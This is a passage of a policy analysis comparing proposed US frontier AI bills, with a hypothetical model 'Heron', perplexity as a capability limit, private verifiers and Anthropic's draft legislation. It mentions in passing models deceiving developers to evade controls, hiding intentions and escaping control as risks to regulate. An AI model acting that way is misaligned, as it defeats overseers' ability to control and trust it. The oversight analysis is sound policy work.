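Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. MONITOR is stricter in one respect, because it would keep a model off the market until somebody approved it, whereas under SAFE the Commerce Secretary would have to step in to stop a release. But SAFE covers models that a company uses only internally, and it is the first bill to address how fast AI improves.

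If SAFE became law on 1 March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028. In this hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model called Heron in October 2028.

| Stage | What happens to Heron | What officials must have settled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer tells the government evaluators in its offices that it wants its staff to start using Heron | Which tests to run |
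| Testing | The evaluators test Heron before the staff use it | Which results are good enough |
| Growth limit | The evaluators check whether Heron is a bigger jump in ability than the developer's limit allows | Whether to require a limit, how to measure ability, and how big a jump to accept |
| Human oversight | The evaluators check how far people, rather than AI, directed the research behind Heron | How much oversight is "meaningful" |
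| Decision | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release or lets it go ahead | How much danger is unacceptable |

Suppose Heron breaks into a well-defended test network in three of ten attempts. If officials have set a limit of two, Heron fails, and the developer knows what it has to fix. If they have only required "adequate" safeguards, the evaluators must decide whether three is too many, and will probably look at how other companies' models did.

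The growth limit could become another plan that companies write for themselves. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre, require each company to set and keep to a limit on how fast its models improve or on the resources used to develop them. They add that, together with the rule on human oversight, this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. But if CAISI accepted whatever limit a company chose, a company that expected rapid progress could choose a high one.

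If the developer finished Heron in June 2027 instead, almost none of these stages would apply. The Commerce Secretary could use only the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. The wait gives officials time to write the standards, but until they finish, the only power in force would be the one that depends most on the Secretary's judgement.

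One part of SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. If Heron broke into a stranger's servers during a test, the owner could seek compensation without showing that Heron had failed a government standard. This would give the developer a reason to be careful about dangers that officials had not thought to test for. Liability would help much less with a catastrophe so large that the developer could not pay for the damage.

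### Measurements that do not yet exist

In June, OpenAI published a proposal called *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*. The Institute for Security and Technology objected in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that Congress can order an evaluation more quickly than anyone can invent a reliable one. The institute argued that the proposal's duties are steps in a sequence and that the early steps are missing. The proposal's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

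The objection also applies to the three bills, though it was not aimed at them. It applies most to SAFE, which would require models to meet a government standard. A regulator with a deadline and no good test might adopt whatever test was available, probably one from the AI companies. The companies would then be helping to design the tests their own models must pass.

OpenAI points out that the government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These resources are a good reason to expect officials to write decent tests for weapons risks. They are less helpful for judging whether a model is hiding its intentions, because the government has no long-standing expertise in that.

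Supporters of legislation reply that the government is already making these decisions without good measurements. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June without publishing a standard for passing. Later, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. If Congress waits until the science is ready, officials will keep improvising under rules the public cannot read.

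In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued for legislation in July but criticised the bill then proposed, the Great American AI Act. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. The three current bills avoid that problem.

The objection supports passing a law in stages more than it supports passing none. A company can report a theft of model weights without a new method of measurement. The July version of FRONTIER also required reports when a model, outside a planned test, deceived its developer to evade controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Inspectors do not need a pass mark to be given access to the companies either, and that access would help them develop one. Congress could impose these duties immediately and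 give the regulator a deadline for setting each numerical limit.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI and Anthropic have already disagreed publicly about what a numerical limit should measure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

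To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. (Models really work with "tokens", which can be parts of words.) For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose the passage has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. Companies might agree, for example, not to go below 3.5 without stronger safeguards.

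The advantages of perplexity are that its formula is public, it takes little computation, and, unlike the tests of Chinese chatbots, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is acceptable. An inspector with access to two companies' models could run the same passages through both.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

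In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, rather than for predicting text. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one had practised breaking into networks thousands of times. A company close to the limit could stop improving text prediction and spend its computing power on reinforcement learning instead. It would get a more capable model without crossing the limit, and more of its progress would come from the type of training in which METR is studying misbehaviour at OpenAI.

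A developer could game the score simply by making the model less confident, for instance by halving the probability of every likely word and spreading the rest over thousands of unlikely ones. In the four-word example, this raises perplexity from 4 to about 8, so the model looks much weaker. But its first choice of word is almost always the same as before, and it can do the same work. An inspector who could examine the model's weights should catch such a crude trick, but might miss a subtler one.

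Somebody would also have to choose the passages. If a passage was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised it and would then look more capable than it is. A model that predicts novels well may also predict computer code poorly, so the results would depend on the subjects chosen. Companies' models also split text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would have to average over characters rather than tokens.

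A regulator could combine perplexity with direct tests of hacking, biology and AI research, which would answer part of Kaplan's criticism. It would then have to choose how to weight the tests, and each company would have a reason to argue for the weighting that made its own models look least powerful. Even a perfect measure of ability would not determine which safeguards are "adequate" at each limit.

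### Private verifiers with a government licence

FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to private assessors called independent verification organisations. Under FRONTIER, the government would license them. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would also have required large developers to hire verifiers licensed by CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

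California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a voluntary version. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI products. Each body would have written its own plan for judging and reducing risk, and the attorney general would have decided whether the plan was good enough. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court.

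That defence would have given developers a reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the most lenient body. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's designation, though perhaps only after its weak certificates had protected some developers from lawsuits.

FRONTIER's audits would be compulsory for larger companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" backed by strong enforcement. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.

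The Foundation for American Innovation supports this division of labour. It argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department, and that competition gives them useful incentives. The department would set minimum qualifications for verifiers, require them to be independent of their clients, and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

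Competition among verifiers would help if developers wanted the most thorough one, but the market for SOC 2 reports suggests many would want the cheapest or quickest. Licensing might keep out the worst firms, but it would not show whether a licensed firm had done a particular audit properly. For example, FedRAMP's accredited assessors reportedly recommended a Microsoft product they had been unable to assess. The new Under Secretary could reduce the risk of poor audits by choosing and paying the verifiers and rechecking their work, as in the Gujarat trial.

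In an earlier piece, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. METR's place at Anthropic currently depends on Anthropic's consent, but under such a law it would not.

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

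Anthropic has responded to the legislation and has also been trying to influence it. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

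Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend it. The government would therefore have to persuade a judge before the model was suspended, whereas under an ordinary appeal a company goes to court after its model is offline.

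A court hearing would have protected Anthropic from the sudden order that took Fable offline. It would also protect other developers from hasty or political decisions, so the proposal isn't purely self-serving. But a judge would need time to understand a technical dispute, and it would be hard to prove that a risk is "imminent" when nobody can measure it well. The draft would also override some state laws on audits, public disclosure and incident reports.

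Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Enforcing that wait would require measuring how much stronger a model is, which again means relying on measures like perplexity.

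Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out new competitors. A large company can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over billions of dollars in revenue, while a small one may give up. A waiting period could also protect the leading companies if every competitor had to slow down at the same time and could not overtake them.

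The charge should be taken seriously, because Anthropic did draft a bill about its own regulation, under which it could pay its evaluators. But a company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad for the public. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own next model, and it might barely affect a company with few strong models to build on. The July version of FRONTIER also exempted smaller developers from its most expensive duties. A startup that had spent $900 million on AI would not have needed a yearly audit, regardless of its revenue.

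Some of the strongest calls for regulation come from groups that do not sell AI. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They also asked that states keep the right to go further. These demands conflict with parts of Anthropic's October draft, so a bill that met them would be hard to describe as Anthropic's.

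The current arrangement doesn't prevent regulatory capture either. The companies in the current federal review have read its framework, which potential competitors have not. A public rule would at least let those competitors see the requirements and object if an established company had written them to suit itself.
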